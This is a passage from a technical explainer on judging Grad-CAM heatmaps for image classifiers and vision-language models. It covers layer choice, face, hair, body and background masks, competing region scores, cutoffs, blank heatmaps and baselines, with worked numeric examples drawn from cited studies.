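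A low face score for a common label such as "happy" could have the same cause, even if the classifier does not rely on hair or background. Zhang and colleagues also gave blank heatmaps a heat share of zero, so the 0.1% for eyeglasses combines blank heatmaps with those that had heat in the wrong place. Reporting the number of blank heatmaps separately would avoid this. Their two networks had the same design, so other classifiers may behave differently.

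### Enlarging and scaling the heatmap

The usual way to enlarge a heatmap is bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the values of the nearest cells. In the "happy" example, a pixel halfway between the centres of the face cell, at 1.5, and the body cell, at 0, gets a value of 0.75. Parts of the body near the face therefore get positive values even though the body cell's value is 0. The enlarged heatmap looks smooth but contains no more detail than the original grid, which has 7 × 7 cells in the network that Zhang and colleagues used.

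Enlargement also assumes that each cell responds only to the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this by altering a photograph in small steps to silence one cell of the final grid and recording which pixels changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small part such as an ear, and others on large areas of the body and background. In the deeper of their face recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. Hair is usually at the top of a portrait, so some of the heat on the hair could come from facial features. These networks recognise identities, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in a network trained on expressions.

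Software often scales each heatmap so that its highest value is 1, which turns the "happy" heatmap into (1, 0.33, 0, 0). This makes heatmaps easy to compare by eye, but a heatmap with a highest value of 0.001 then looks as intense as one with a highest value of 10. Region shares stay the same because scaling divides every region's heat by the same number. Average heat over many photographs can change, because without scaling, the photographs with the most heat dominate the average.

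Another common method subtracts the lowest value and then divides by the range. The subtraction changes nothing if the heatmap already contains a zero, but otherwise it exaggerates the differences between cells. In a heatmap of (5, 4, 4, 3) where the first cell is the face, the face's region share is 5/16, or 31%. Subtracting 3 from each cell and dividing by 2 gives (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which raises the face's share to 50%. Region scores are therefore safer to compute from the values before this step. Neither method works on a blank heatmap, because both would divide zero by zero.

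### Choosing the layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layers as the best compromise between meaning and location. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but when they tried earlier layers of a residual network, the heatmaps became much worse at distinguishing between labels. In the region test, using an earlier layer could therefore produce similar scores for "happy" and "sports" even if the network used different evidence for them.

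To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, software takes the first number in every patch's list as one feature map, the second number as another, and so on. Most vision transformers also have a class token, an extra list that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. The software has to remove this token before arranging the patches in a grid.

The advice to use the last layer can fail for vision transformers. A standard vision transformer computes its class scores from the class token alone, so changing a patch after the last layer has no effect on the scores. The gradients for the patches are therefore zero, and the heatmap is almost blank. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, using one photograph of a terrier and one common transformer. They could produce well over 100 plausible heatmaps by varying the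 layer, the point within the layer and how they averaged the gradients. Some heatmaps were hottest on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more convincing results than the last one.

If a classifier relies on the background, a faithful heatmap should look wrong to someone who expects it to highlight the face. Researchers who choose the layer with the most sensible-looking heatmaps therefore make the classifier more likely to appear to use the regions they expect. They can avoid this by fixing the layer and the expected regions in advance, and by reporting whether other layers rank the regions differently.

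Wall and colleagues found that papers often don't explain these choices. Of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on vision transformers, 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did. Readers can't reproduce a heatmap unless the paper specifies the layer and the point within it, the score, how the class token was treated and how averaging was done.

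### Heatmaps for a generated word

Dogan and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model built on the language model Mistral-7B. They asked it to describe the emotion or activity in at most 50 to 60 words, using a label from a fixed list. They calculated gradients from the score of the label word back through the language model to the image encoder, the vision transformer that processes the photograph. The formulas are the same as before, with y as the score of the label word and Z = 24 × 24 = 576.

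They took the feature maps from layer 9 of the image encoder, which they describe as a late block. The LLaVA-NeXT configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 24 layers in the encoder, so layer 9 is in the first half when counting from the input. It would be fairly late only if they counted backward from the output, which would make it the sixteenth layer from the input.

In an early or middle layer, the patches have mixed less, so heat over the mouth is more likely to come from the mouth. But the features may be simpler and less specific to a label, as Selvaraju and colleagues found for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM also has to approximate more layers linearly. If the layers are counted from the input, similar region scores for different labels could be partly due to the choice of layer.

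Repeating the calculation at several layers would test this. Layer 23, the second-to-last layer, is the natural comparison because the language model receives its output, according to the configuration file. Layer 24 can't be used because its output never reaches the language model, so the gradient there is zero.

The label word can also appear more than once. The model sometimes repeats the list of options before stating its answer, for example "the activity shown is sports". Dogan and colleagues then use the "sports" that states the answer. If the model states the answer and then comments on the sport, they use the first mention. For "helping and caring", they use whichever of "helping" or "caring" comes first in the answer. This is sensible, because once the model has written "helping and", the wording alone makes "caring" very likely.

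If the model gives no valid label, Dogan and colleagues compute no heatmap and leave the photograph out of the average. Those photographs may well be the ambiguous ones, so a study should report how many it excluded. Photographs with a wrong label stay in the average because the study's pseudocode does not compare the generated label with the dataset's label. An average for angry photographs may therefore include heatmaps for the label "neutral". This could matter a great deal, since the model chose the dataset's label for only 93 of the 242 angry photographs in PHASE.

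### Newer methods for generated text

Earlier words in an answer can distort the heatmap for a later one. The supplement to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an answer where ordinary class activation mapping gave extremely high values for the word "with" and for a full stop, higher than for the objects in the picture. Li and colleagues estimate how much of each word's heatmap comes from earlier words, remove that part, and filter out the remaining noise.

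*GLIMPSE* (2025) points out that gradients often fade or fluctuate over a long generated answer, which produces fragmented heatmaps. Asking for the label alone, or for the label first, would leave less text before the label word than asking for longer descriptions, as Dogan and colleagues did.

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) moves the calculation into the language model. Each layer of that model has several attention heads, which control how much the next word draws on each image patch and each earlier word. For every layer, DEX-AR estimates the score that the generated word would get from that layer's output and differentiates that score with respect to the attention values. It gives a head zero weight if the head's largest gradient for a piece of text exceeds its largest gradient for an image patch. It then multiplies the remaining heads' gradients by their weights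 and adds them up to get one heatmap per word.

DEX-AR doesn't always outperform Grad-CAM. Bousselham and colleagues asked several models to classify photographs and measured how much of the heat fell inside the objects' outlines. On LLaVA-1.5, an older relative of LLaVA-NeXT, the share was 27.75% for DEX-AR and 19.30% for Grad-CAM. On PaliGemma, another vision-language model, it was 20.43% for DEX-AR and 26.95% for Grad-CAM.

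They also replaced the hottest pixels with an average colour and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. A higher score means the pixels highlighted by the heatmap mattered more. For photographs of objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 2.31 with DEX-AR and 1.43 with Grad-CAM. For questions about photographs, which are closer to asking for an emotion or activity, the scores were nearly equal at 0.93 and 0.91. As Wall and colleagues note, such comparisons test one adaptation of Grad-CAM, and another choice of layer might have done better or worse.

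DEX-AR also gives each word a weight based on how far its largest image gradient exceeds its largest text gradient. Bousselham and colleagues use these weights to keep filler words out of the heatmap for a whole sentence. The region test uses only the label word, so it has no filler to remove, but the weight could still help detect a label word that depends more strongly on some piece of text than on any image patch. Such a word has a weight of zero, but its region shares still add up to 100%.

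## Dividing the image into regions and scoring each one

The enlarged heatmap gives every pixel a value, but the predictions are about the face, hair, body and background. Researchers therefore assign each pixel to a region and reduce each region's values to a single score. Choices at both steps can change which region scores highest, even when the heatmap stays the same.

### Boxes and masks

The simplest region is a rectangular box around a face or person. Many face and person detectors output boxes, but a box also includes pixels outside the face or person. If a face is an ellipse that just touches the sides of its box, it fills π/4, or 79%, of the box, and the other 21% is hair, neck or background. The box around a person with outstretched arms may contain more background than person. A mask marks only the pixels that belong to the face or person.

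Dogan and colleagues used the RetinaFace face detector to draw a tight box around each face, and a hair segmentation model from the MediaPipe toolkit to mark the hair pixel by pixel. They took the person boxes from the PHASE annotations and counted all remaining pixels as background.

A face parser produces finer masks by assigning every pixel of a portrait to a class. Borsukiewicz, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, used a parser with 19 classes, including the nose, each eye, each lip, hair, neck, clothes, hats and eyeglasses. With masks like these, a researcher can check whether the heat for "happy" is on the mouth specifically. The researcher must also decide whether accessories count as part of the face. That choice greatly affects the face score for one of the ten people whose results the study lists, because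 eyeglasses made up 15.0% of that person's hottest pixels.

Aligning all the faces and drawing the regions once takes less work. Ventura, Masip and Lapedriza did this in *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, marking the eyes, nose and mouth on an average face. But facial features move with expression. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues aligned two photographs of the same person, the edge of the lips in one fell on the cheek in the other, while the eyebrows still matched. A fixed template is therefore least reliable around the mouth, the region that matters most for "happy".

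### Making the regions disjoint

The regions' shares of the heat add up to 100% only if each pixel belongs to exactly one region. The raw boxes and masks overlap, since a fringe lies inside the face box and the face lies inside the person box. Assigning pixels in order of priority removes the overlap, for example to hair first, then the face, then the body, and the rest to the background.

Dogan and colleagues defined the body as the part of each person box below the bottom of the face box. This excludes everything beside or above the face, so a tennis player's raised arm counts as background. Heat on that arm would lower the body score for "sports" and raise the background score, even though the body score is meant to include such evidence.

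They describe their regions as disjoint but don't say how to assign a fringe inside the face box or long hair that falls over the shoulders. Anyone repeating the test would need a rule for these overlaps. Women have longer hair than men on average, so a rule that gives overlapping pixels to the body would count more hair as body in photographs of women.

Boxes can overlap if the aim is only to list the objects in areas with high heatmap values. Doulfoukar and colleagues used a detector for 601 kinds of object and kept every box with an average heatmap value above 0.3, a cutoff they chose by inspecting a limited set of images. The same high-value pixels can count towards a person, a face and a mouth, so these averages can't be converted into each object's share of the heatmap total.

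### Photographs with several people

When a photograph shows several people, researchers must decide whose face and body to score. Borsukiewicz and colleagues discarded images with more than one face or none, and kept 13,445 of 13,838. This works for celebrity portraits, but it would remove many photographs of caring, which usually involves at least two people.

Dogan and colleagues kept only the person boxes annotated with the label they were testing, so other people's bodies counted as background. They don't mention filtering faces this way, so a spectator's face may have counted as face even though the spectator's body counted as background.

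A fifth region for other people would avoid this inconsistency. In a photograph of a nurse and a patient, it would separate heat on the patient, whose presence is evidence of caring, from heat on the wall behind them. Researchers should add this region before they see the scores, because the number of regions affects each region's share.

### How precisely a heatmap can locate heat

The heatmap may be too coarse for the masks, however accurate they are. A 7 × 7 heatmap of an image 224 pixels wide has cells 32 pixels wide, so a face 32 pixels wide gets only one cell. One of the layers that Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined had a 3 × 3 grid, which they considered too coarse to match with any facial feature, so they used layers near the input instead.

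Enlarging the heatmap causes a further problem, because bilinear interpolation spreads heat into neighbouring cells. Suppose one cell has a value of 1 and all the others have 0. Along a horizontal line through the hot cell, the enlarged values fall steadily from 1 at its centre to 0 at the centres of the cells on either side. The graph of these values is a triangle two cells wide and 1 high, with an area of 1. The two tips beyond the hot cell are each half a cell wide and 1/2 high, so each has an area of 1/8, which leaves 3/4 inside the cell. The same happens vertically, so the cell keeps (3/4)², or about 56%, of its heat.

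The remaining 44% of the heat goes to the surrounding cells, with 9.4% in each of the four that share a side with the hot cell and 1.6% in each of the four diagonal neighbours. If the face fills the hot cell and the hair fills the cell above, the hair's mean activation is one sixth of the face's, even though the hair's cell had a value of 0. A face half as wide and half as tall, in the middle of the hot cell, would contain only 19% of the heat.

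Larger faces lose a smaller share of their heat. If a square face covers n × n equally hot cells and all other cells are cold, it keeps (1 − 1/(4n))² of the heat, or 84% when n is 3. A face three cells wide spans three sevenths of the image's width on a 7 × 7 grid, but only one eighth on the 24 × 24 grid that Dogan and colleagues used.

Scoring the original grid instead of the enlarged heatmap avoids leakage between cells. Each cell's heat is divided among the regions in proportion to the area they occupy in that cell, though this still can't show which part of the cell the heat belongs to. If the two methods rank the regions differently, the regions are probably too small for the heatmap's resolution.

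In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) note that heatmaps from the last layer tend to cover large objects incompletely and spill into the background around small ones. Their method groups image locations with similar features and gives each group its average value. On a standard set of labelled photographs, this raised the overlap with the objects' true outlines from 46.5% to 60.1%. But the method is meant to find whole objects. If a classifier uses only the mouth, the heatmap should cover only the mouth, and averaging over similar skin could spread the heat across the cheeks.

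### What each score measures

The table lists the main ways to score a region. The last three first apply a cutoff to the heatmap, and "hot pixels" are the pixels above the cutoff.

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Region's total heat ÷ its number of pixels | How hot is the region on average? |
| Region share | Region's mean activation ÷ sum of all regions' mean activations | How does the region's average compare with the others? |
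| Heat share | Region's total heat ÷ heat in the whole image | How much of the heat is in the region? |
| Heat share ÷ area share | Region's mean activation ÷ mean of the whole image | Does the region have more heat than its size would predict? |
| Pointing game | Images with the hottest point in the region ÷ all images | How often is the peak in the region? |
| Ground truth coverage | Hot pixels in the region ÷ all pixels in the region | How much of the region is hot? |
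| Saliency coverage | Hot pixels in the region ÷ all hot pixels | How much of the hot area is in the region? |
| Intersection over union | Hot pixels in the region ÷ pixels that are hot, in the region or both | How closely does the hot area match the region? |

Heat share has several names. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) calls it the energy-based pointing game, although the measure does not use the hottest point. Arras, Osman and Samek call it relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). *Playing the network backward* (2026) calls it the "inside-mass ratio" and also reports the pointing game.

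### One image, two winners

Suppose the face, hair, body and background cover 4%, 2%, 24% and 70% of a photograph, and their mean activations are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each region's heat is its area multiplied by its mean activation.

| Region | Area (%) | Mean activation | Area × mean | Region share (%) | Heat share (%) | Heat share ÷ area share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 37.5 | 9.8 | 2.44 |
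| Hair | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 2.03 |
| Body | 24 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 18.8 | 29.3 | 1.22 |
| Background | 70 | 0.2 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 56.9 | 0.81 |

The mean activations add up to 1.6, so the face's region share is 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. The total heat is 24.6, so the face's heat share is 2.4/24.6 = 9.8%. The face has the highest region share, but the background has the highest heat share. The two measures rank the regions in almost opposite orders because the regions with the highest mean activations in this photograph are also the smallest.

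The scores convert into each other through area. Let pᵣ be the fraction of the image that region r covers and mᵣ its mean activation:

heat share of r = pᵣmᵣ / Σ pm

region share of r = mᵣ / Σ m

Dividing the heat share by the area pᵣ leaves mᵣ / Σ pm. The sum Σ pm is the mean activation of the whole image, here 0.246, so the face's ratio is 0.6/0.246 = 2.44. This denominator is the same for every region, so it cancels when each ratio is divided by the sum of all four. The result is the region share:

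region share of r = (heat shareᵣ / pᵣ) / Σ (heat share / p)

To go the other way, multiply each region share by the region's area and divide by the sum of the products:

heat share of r = (pᵣ × region shareᵣ) / Σ (p × region share)

For the face, 4 × 37.5 = 150, the four products add up to 1,537.5, and 150/1,537.5 = 9.8%.

Heat share is the natural score for measuring where the positive evidence comes from. A class activation map splits the class score among the locations, and Grad-CAM does so approximately, so a large region with moderate values can contribute more than a small, hot one. Dogan and colleagues report region shares but describe them as the average proportion of the model's attention that each region receives, which is closer to heat share. In the example, the background has a region share of 12.5% but contains more than half of the heat.

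Heat share has the opposite weakness, because it favours large regions. Arras and colleagues tested heatmaps on computer-generated scenes of geometric objects, using questions about a single object. For one simple gradient method, the average heat share inside that object was 49% over all correctly answered questions, but 82% when the object covered at least 1,000 pixels. They suggest that questions about large objects are easier, but even a completely uniform heatmap would have more of its heat inside a larger object.

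The ratio of heat share to area share corrects for region size, with a neutral value of 1 for every region when the heatmap is even. But it does not show how much of the total heat a region has. A face with a ratio of 2.44 can have a heat share of only 9.8%, so it helps to report the heat share as well.

Region share also depends on how the rest of the image is divided. Splitting the background in the example into grass and sky, each with a mean activation of 0.2, lowers the face's region share from 37.5% to 33.3% but doesn't change its heat share. Merging the face and hair into a "head" region instead produces a mean activation of 0.57 and a region share of 53.1%, although the separate shares of face and hair add up to 68.8%.

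### Small regions, missing regions and bad masks

A small region can have the highest mean activation by accident. If a hot cell covers part of the face and all of one ear, the ear's average includes only hot pixels, while cooler pixels elsewhere lower the face's average. Doulfoukar and colleagues found an image in which an ear outscored the face in this way. They suggest taking the box's size into account or replacing boxes with masks. A minimum region size of one heatmap cell would be a simple safeguard. On a 7 × 7 grid, one cell is 2.04% of the image, so the hair in the worked example, at 2%, would be slightly too small.

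When an image lacks one region, the region shares of the others rise. Suppose the person in the example has no hair, so the 2% of the image that was hair is now background, and the background's mean activation is still 0.2. The sum of the mean activations falls to 1.1, so the face's region share rises from 37.5% to 54.5%. Its heat share rises only from 9.8% to 10.0%. If more of the men than the women in a dataset are bald, men could have a higher average region share for the face even if the model treats everyone the same.

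Dogan and colleagues divide by the sum over the regions available in each image, so a region's share depends on which other regions are present. The simplest remedy is to compare only images that have the same regions. Another is to divide the face's mean activation by the background's, which gives 3 with or without the hair.

Mask errors affect the two shares differently. If a hair segmenter finds only half of the hair in the example and the rest becomes background, the hair's heat share falls by half, from 4.1% to 2.0%. Its region share stays at about 31% because both halves have the same mean activation. If the segmenter instead finds all the hair but adds an equal area of background, the hair's mean activation falls to 0.35, which lowers its region share to 24.1%, but its heat share rises to 5.7%.

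Random errors mostly add noise, but errors that differ between groups can create differences in hair or face scores that don't come from the classifier under test. For example, a segmenter might include more background around loose curls than around straight hair, or confuse closely cropped hair with dark skin. A face detector might miss faces in profile, which could be more common in photographs of sports than in photographs labelled "happy". Researchers can check for this by drawing masks by hand for a random sample from each group and seeing whether the differences remain.

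### The hottest point

The pointing game checks only whether the heatmap's peak falls inside a region. It needs no cutoff and works with boxes, but it doesn't count heat away from the peak. "Women also Snowboard" used it with the outlines of people.

Its result also depends on how much error it tolerates. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) uses a standard implementation that counts a peak up to 15 pixels outside the target as a hit. For a face of 40 × 40 pixels, this tolerance enlarges the target from 1,600 pixels to about 4,700. Without a tolerance, a small face may be impossible to hit, because bilinear interpolation puts the peak at the centre of a grid cell. On a 7 × 7 grid these centres are 32 pixels apart, so a face that lies between them can't contain the peak.

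A region's position can also affect its score. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image gives good results on ordinary photographs, because the main object is often there. A high face score on portraits may therefore reflect how photographers frame faces more than how the classifier works.

An extended version of the game uses more of the heatmap. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes it as keeping the pixels that hold a chosen percentage of the total heat, measuring accuracy, and repeating this for other percentages. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) adopted it because earlier researchers had found the original too easy. In that paper, the score is the fraction of the kept pixels that lie inside the target. At 100% of the heat, every pixel with a positive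 value counts, so if the whole heatmap is positive, the score equals the target's share of the image area, however the heat is distributed.

### Overlap after a cutoff

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels. S contains the pixels that a heatmap marks as important, and G, for "ground truth", contains those that people marked as relevant. They define three scores, where |G ∩ S| is the number of pixels in both sets and |G ∪ S| is the number in at least one of them:

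ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

intersection over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Suppose the face covers 4% of an image and the hot pixels cover 3%, half of them on the face. The overlap is 1.5% of the image, so ground truth coverage is 1.5/4 = 37.5%, saliency coverage is 1.5/3 = 50%, and intersection over union is 1.5/(4 + 3 − 1.5) = 27%. With a lower cutoff, the hot pixels might cover 12% of the image and the overlap might grow to 3.6%. Ground truth coverage rises to 90% and saliency coverage falls to 30%, but intersection over union is almost unchanged at 29%, even though the hot pixels missed most of the face at the first cutoff and extend far beyond it at the second. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) calls these cases underestimating and overestimating the object, and uses the two coverage scores to tell them apart.

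For "happy", saliency coverage is usually the most useful of the three scores. If the hot pixels cover exactly the mouth, and the mouth is an eighth of the face, saliency coverage is 100% but the other two scores are 12.5%. Ventura and colleagues chose saliency coverage, which they call recall, for this reason when they tested a network that rates people's apparent personality from video frames. They kept the pixels above 80% of each heatmap's maximum and compared them with a box around the face. Saliency coverage averaged 0.76, but this describes few of the heatmaps well, because 72.8% scored at least 0.9 and the rest must have averaged about 0.4 or less. They concluded that the face provided most of the information. Retraining on cropped faces supported this, with a mean accuracy of 0.912, compared with 0.909 for whole frames.

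Boggust and colleagues also consider whether the model classified the image correctly. High saliency coverage with low ground truth coverage means that the model used only part of the object, such as a tractor's tyre. If the classification is correct, that part was enough for this photograph, but it might not be for others. Low saliency coverage with high ground truth coverage means that the heat covers both the object and its surroundings, such as a streetcar and its tracks.

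Heat outside the marked region is not always a fault. A dermatologist used these scores to examine a network that classifies skin lesions as cancerous or benign. Some heatmaps covered the skin around the lesion, which the dermatologist found interesting because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible border. But in many other images the network seemed to rely on irrelevant skin or on objects that appeared only in benign images, and the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model."

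Researchers have set the cutoff in different ways. For one gradient method, Boggust and colleagues kept pixels more than one standard deviation above the heatmap's mean. They found that methods with smooth, continuous hot areas, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than methods with scattered hot pixels, and they advise comparing scores only within one method. Arras and colleagues take the K hottest pixels in the image, where K is the number of pixels in the target, and report the fraction inside the target. A few extreme values outside the target affect this score less than they affect heat share, because the score depends only on how the pixels rank by heat.

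### How the cutoff changes the ranking

The face-recognition study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues shows how much a cutoff can matter. They used images of 1,000 celebrities to analyse nine networks that recognise people by comparing photographs. Their method resembles Grad-CAM but differentiates the similarity between two photographs of the same person instead of a class score. It also weights each location by its own gradient rather than averaging the gradients over the map.

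For each cutoff, they counted how many of the pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores lay in each facial area. The table gives the percentages for one of the smaller networks, AF_R18. "Whole face" is the sum of the parser's classes for facial skin, nose, eyes, eyebrows, lips and inner mouth.

| Pixels kept | Whole face | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest 0.01% | 93.2 | 30.3 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
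| Hottest 0.1% | 91.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Hottest 0.5% | 89.2 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Hottest 2% | 85.8 | 17.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Hottest 10% | 79.2 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| All activated pixels | 78.3 | 10.8 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

The eyes contain more than six times as many of the hottest 0.01% of pixels as the hair. The two regions contain equal numbers of the hottest 2%, and the hair contains more than four times as many activated pixels overall as the eyes. Depending on the cutoff, someone could use the same heatmaps to argue that the network relies more on the eyes or more on the hair.

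These percentages are shares of pixels, not weighted by how hot each pixel is. Nearly the whole face is activated at least slightly, so the last row mainly reflects the size of each area. Dividing the first row by the last roughly corrects for size. By this measure, the eyes are 5.4 times as common among the hottest pixels as among all activated ones, the nose 2.8 times, and the hair 0.2 times. The nose has the largest share of any single feature, but it is less prominent than the eyes relative to its size. The order is reversed in another network, IR_CASIA, where the nose is 3.6 times as common among the hottest 1% of pixels as among all activated ones, and the eyes 1.3 times.

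The study emphasises the hottest 1% of pixels, but its figures for that cutoff don't quite fit the others. For AF_R18, the background's share is 4.5% at a cutoff of 0.75%, falls to 3.8% at 1%, and rises to 4.9% at 1.25%. The figures for 1% and for all activated pixels appear in separate tables, so they may come from a different calculation. The trend from 0.01% to 10% does not depend on these figures.

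A high cutoff can also exclude most of the heat. In one example, Borsukiewicz and colleagues kept only pixels above half of the maximum, and more than 88% of these were on the nose. Thousands of other pixels were about a tenth as strong as the hottest ones. Five thousand of these would contain as much heat as 500 at full strength. Heat share includes these weaker pixels, which any score based on the cutoff counts as zero.

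### Blank heatmaps and averages

If a heatmap is zero everywhere, region share and heat share are both undefined because they divide zero by zero. The heatmap also has no single hottest point for the pointing game to use. Software that breaks ties by picking the first pixel will choose the top left corner, which usually counts as background.

Arras and colleagues found some blank Grad-CAM heatmaps and discarded them, while Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a heat share of zero. Suppose 40 of 100 heatmaps are blank and the face's heat share averages 50% in the other 60. Discarding the blank ones gives an average of 50%, and counting them as zero gives 30%. The 50% figure describes only the images in which Grad-CAM found positive evidence, which is another reason to report the number of blank heatmaps.

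Averages over many images also depend on whether each image or each pixel counts equally. Suppose a close-up has a face of 20,000 pixels with a mean activation of 0.2, and a distant shot has a face of 500 pixels with a mean activation of 0.8. Averaging the two means gives 0.5. Pooling all the face pixels gives 0.21, because almost all of them come from the close-up. Similarly, pooling heat share across images gives more weight to images with more total heat.

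Dogan and colleagues calculate region shares for each image and then average them, so every photograph counts equally. This suits a question about typical photographs, but it gives full weight to faces too small for the heatmap to locate. Published averages can't be converted from region share to heat share, even if the average areas are known, because the conversion requires the areas in each image. A study that reports both scores therefore needs to calculate both for each image before averaging.

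## Judging region scores against a baseline, with a 2026 study as the example

A region's share of the heatmap means little without a comparison to the share it could get if the model hadn't used the expected cue. The simplest baseline is a flat heatmap, which gives each region a share of 0.25 with four regions and 0.333 with three.

Real heatmaps are uneven, though, and random heat doesn't average out to the flat-map baseline of 0.25. Suppose each heatmap has a single hot spot in a random place and zeros elsewhere, and the face covers 4% of every photograph. The hot spot then falls on the face in 4% of the photographs. The face's region share is 1 in those photographs and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.04. With two equally hot spots, the average shares are 0.04 for the hair (2% of the area), 0.07 for the face (4%), 0.31 for the body (24%) and 0.58 for the rest of the image (70%). The averages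 approach 0.25 only as the heat becomes more even. Random heat therefore tends to put large regions above the baseline and small ones below it, even though each region's mean activation already takes its area into account.

### A blob in the centre

Heat can also be concentrated in one part of the frame. Photographers often put people in the middle, so a round blob of heat at the centre of every image would score well on faces without any model. On a 5 × 5 grid, such a blob might have a value of 1 in the central cell, 0.5 in the eight cells around it and 0.1 in the sixteen cells at the edge. In a portrait, the hair might fill the top three of the eight inner cells, the face the other five and the central cell, and the background the edge. Dividing each region's mean heat by the sum of the three means gives shares of 0.49 for the face, 0.42 for the hair and 0.08 for the background. A classifier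 with a face share of 0.45 on such portraits would score above the flat-map baseline of 0.333 but below the blob's 0.49.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) includes a baseline of this kind for the pointing game. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, always pointing at the centre hit the right object 69.6% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 86.6% on one network and 90.4% on another, while an older method, deconvolution, scored 67.5% and 68.6%, slightly worse than using no heatmap. On a subset of difficult images, the centre scored 42.4% and Grad-CAM scored 74.0% and 82.3%. On MSCOCO, which has smaller objects, the centre scored 27.8% and Grad-CAM scored 54.2% and 57.3%.

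### Masks from another photograph

Heatmaps may favor certain positions, such as the upper half of the frame, in ways that a round blob doesn't capture. To test for this, researchers can score each heatmap with the masks from a different photograph. If the face share stays the same, the heat lies where faces usually are and doesn't follow the face in its own photograph. Repeating this with many random pairings gives the range of shares to expect by chance. This baseline also accounts for random hot spots, because it uses the model's own heatmaps, however patchy they are.

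In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays and tested whether eight heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, located it. For comparison, they averaged the outlines that experts had drawn on other patients' X-rays and used that average as the map for every test image. Their score combines saliency coverage and ground truth coverage over all cutoffs, and a perfect score is 1.

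The average outline, which was the same for every patient, located the disease at least as well as Grad-CAM. For a collapsed lung, it scored 0.142. Grad-CAM's score was not significantly different, and only XRAI did better, at 0.224. For pneumonia, the average outline scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519.

Vision-language models may assign high relevance to certain image positions regardless of what the photograph shows. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) reports that when such a model received a plain black image and an ordinary question, fewer than 10% of the image patches accounted for more than half of the total relevance. The pattern was similar for other meaningless images and questions. The relevance scores came from a method other than Grad-CAM, which might give different results. A researcher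 could check by computing the Grad-CAM heatmap for a black image and scoring it with the masks from real photographs.

Borrowed masks work badly when every photograph has the same layout. If all the faces are in the middle, a classifier that uses the face will get the same face share from each photograph's own masks and from borrowed ones. The borrowed-mask baseline is therefore more informative for the varied scenes in PHASE than for the close-ups in RAF-DB. Research on predicting where people look in a picture has a related problem. A common correction there uses the points that people looked at in other images, and *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that it can favour methods biased towards the edges.

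### A network with random weights

A heatmap can highlight the person in each photograph even if the network has learned nothing. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) added up the final feature maps of a convolutional network with random weights, without using any labels. They drew a box from the cells above the average and counted it as correct if its intersection over union with the object's true box was at least 50%. On ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, 48.2% of the boxes from the untrained network were correct, compared with 51.9% from a trained one.

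Cao and Wu suggest that the background usually has less texture than the object, and that the ReLU steps in successive layers turn smooth areas into zeros. As evidence, the untrained network's accuracy fell to 36.6% when they replaced its ReLUs with a function that doesn't produce those zeros. If they are right, hair could show more heat than skin simply because it has more texture.

The gap was wider with class activation mapping, which uses the weights for a label. The untrained network scored 33.8% and the trained one 52.9%. A vision transformer scored 40.5% untrained and 50.9% trained when Cao and Wu added up its features. The size of the effect depends on the network and the method, so researchers need to compute this baseline for the model they are testing. An untrained vision-language model would write nonsense, so they would have to give it the trained model's answer and calculate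 the score of the label word in that answer.

A heatmap can pass this test and still do worse than another baseline. In the X-ray study, Grad-CAM located both diseases better with trained networks than with untrained ones, so training had affected the heatmaps. For pneumonia, however, it did worse than the average of other patients' boxes, which is a guess based on where pneumonia usually appears. Randomising the weights can also test the heatmap method itself.

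### A different label on the same photograph

The most direct comparison for the region test uses the same photograph and model and changes only the label. Researchers compute one heatmap for "happy" and another for "sports", score both with the same masks, and subtract one score from the other. The face's size, position and texture are the same in both cases, and so are any errors in the masks. If the face share is 0.40 for "happy" and 0.39 for "sports", nearly all of the 0.40 is not specific to the "happy" label.

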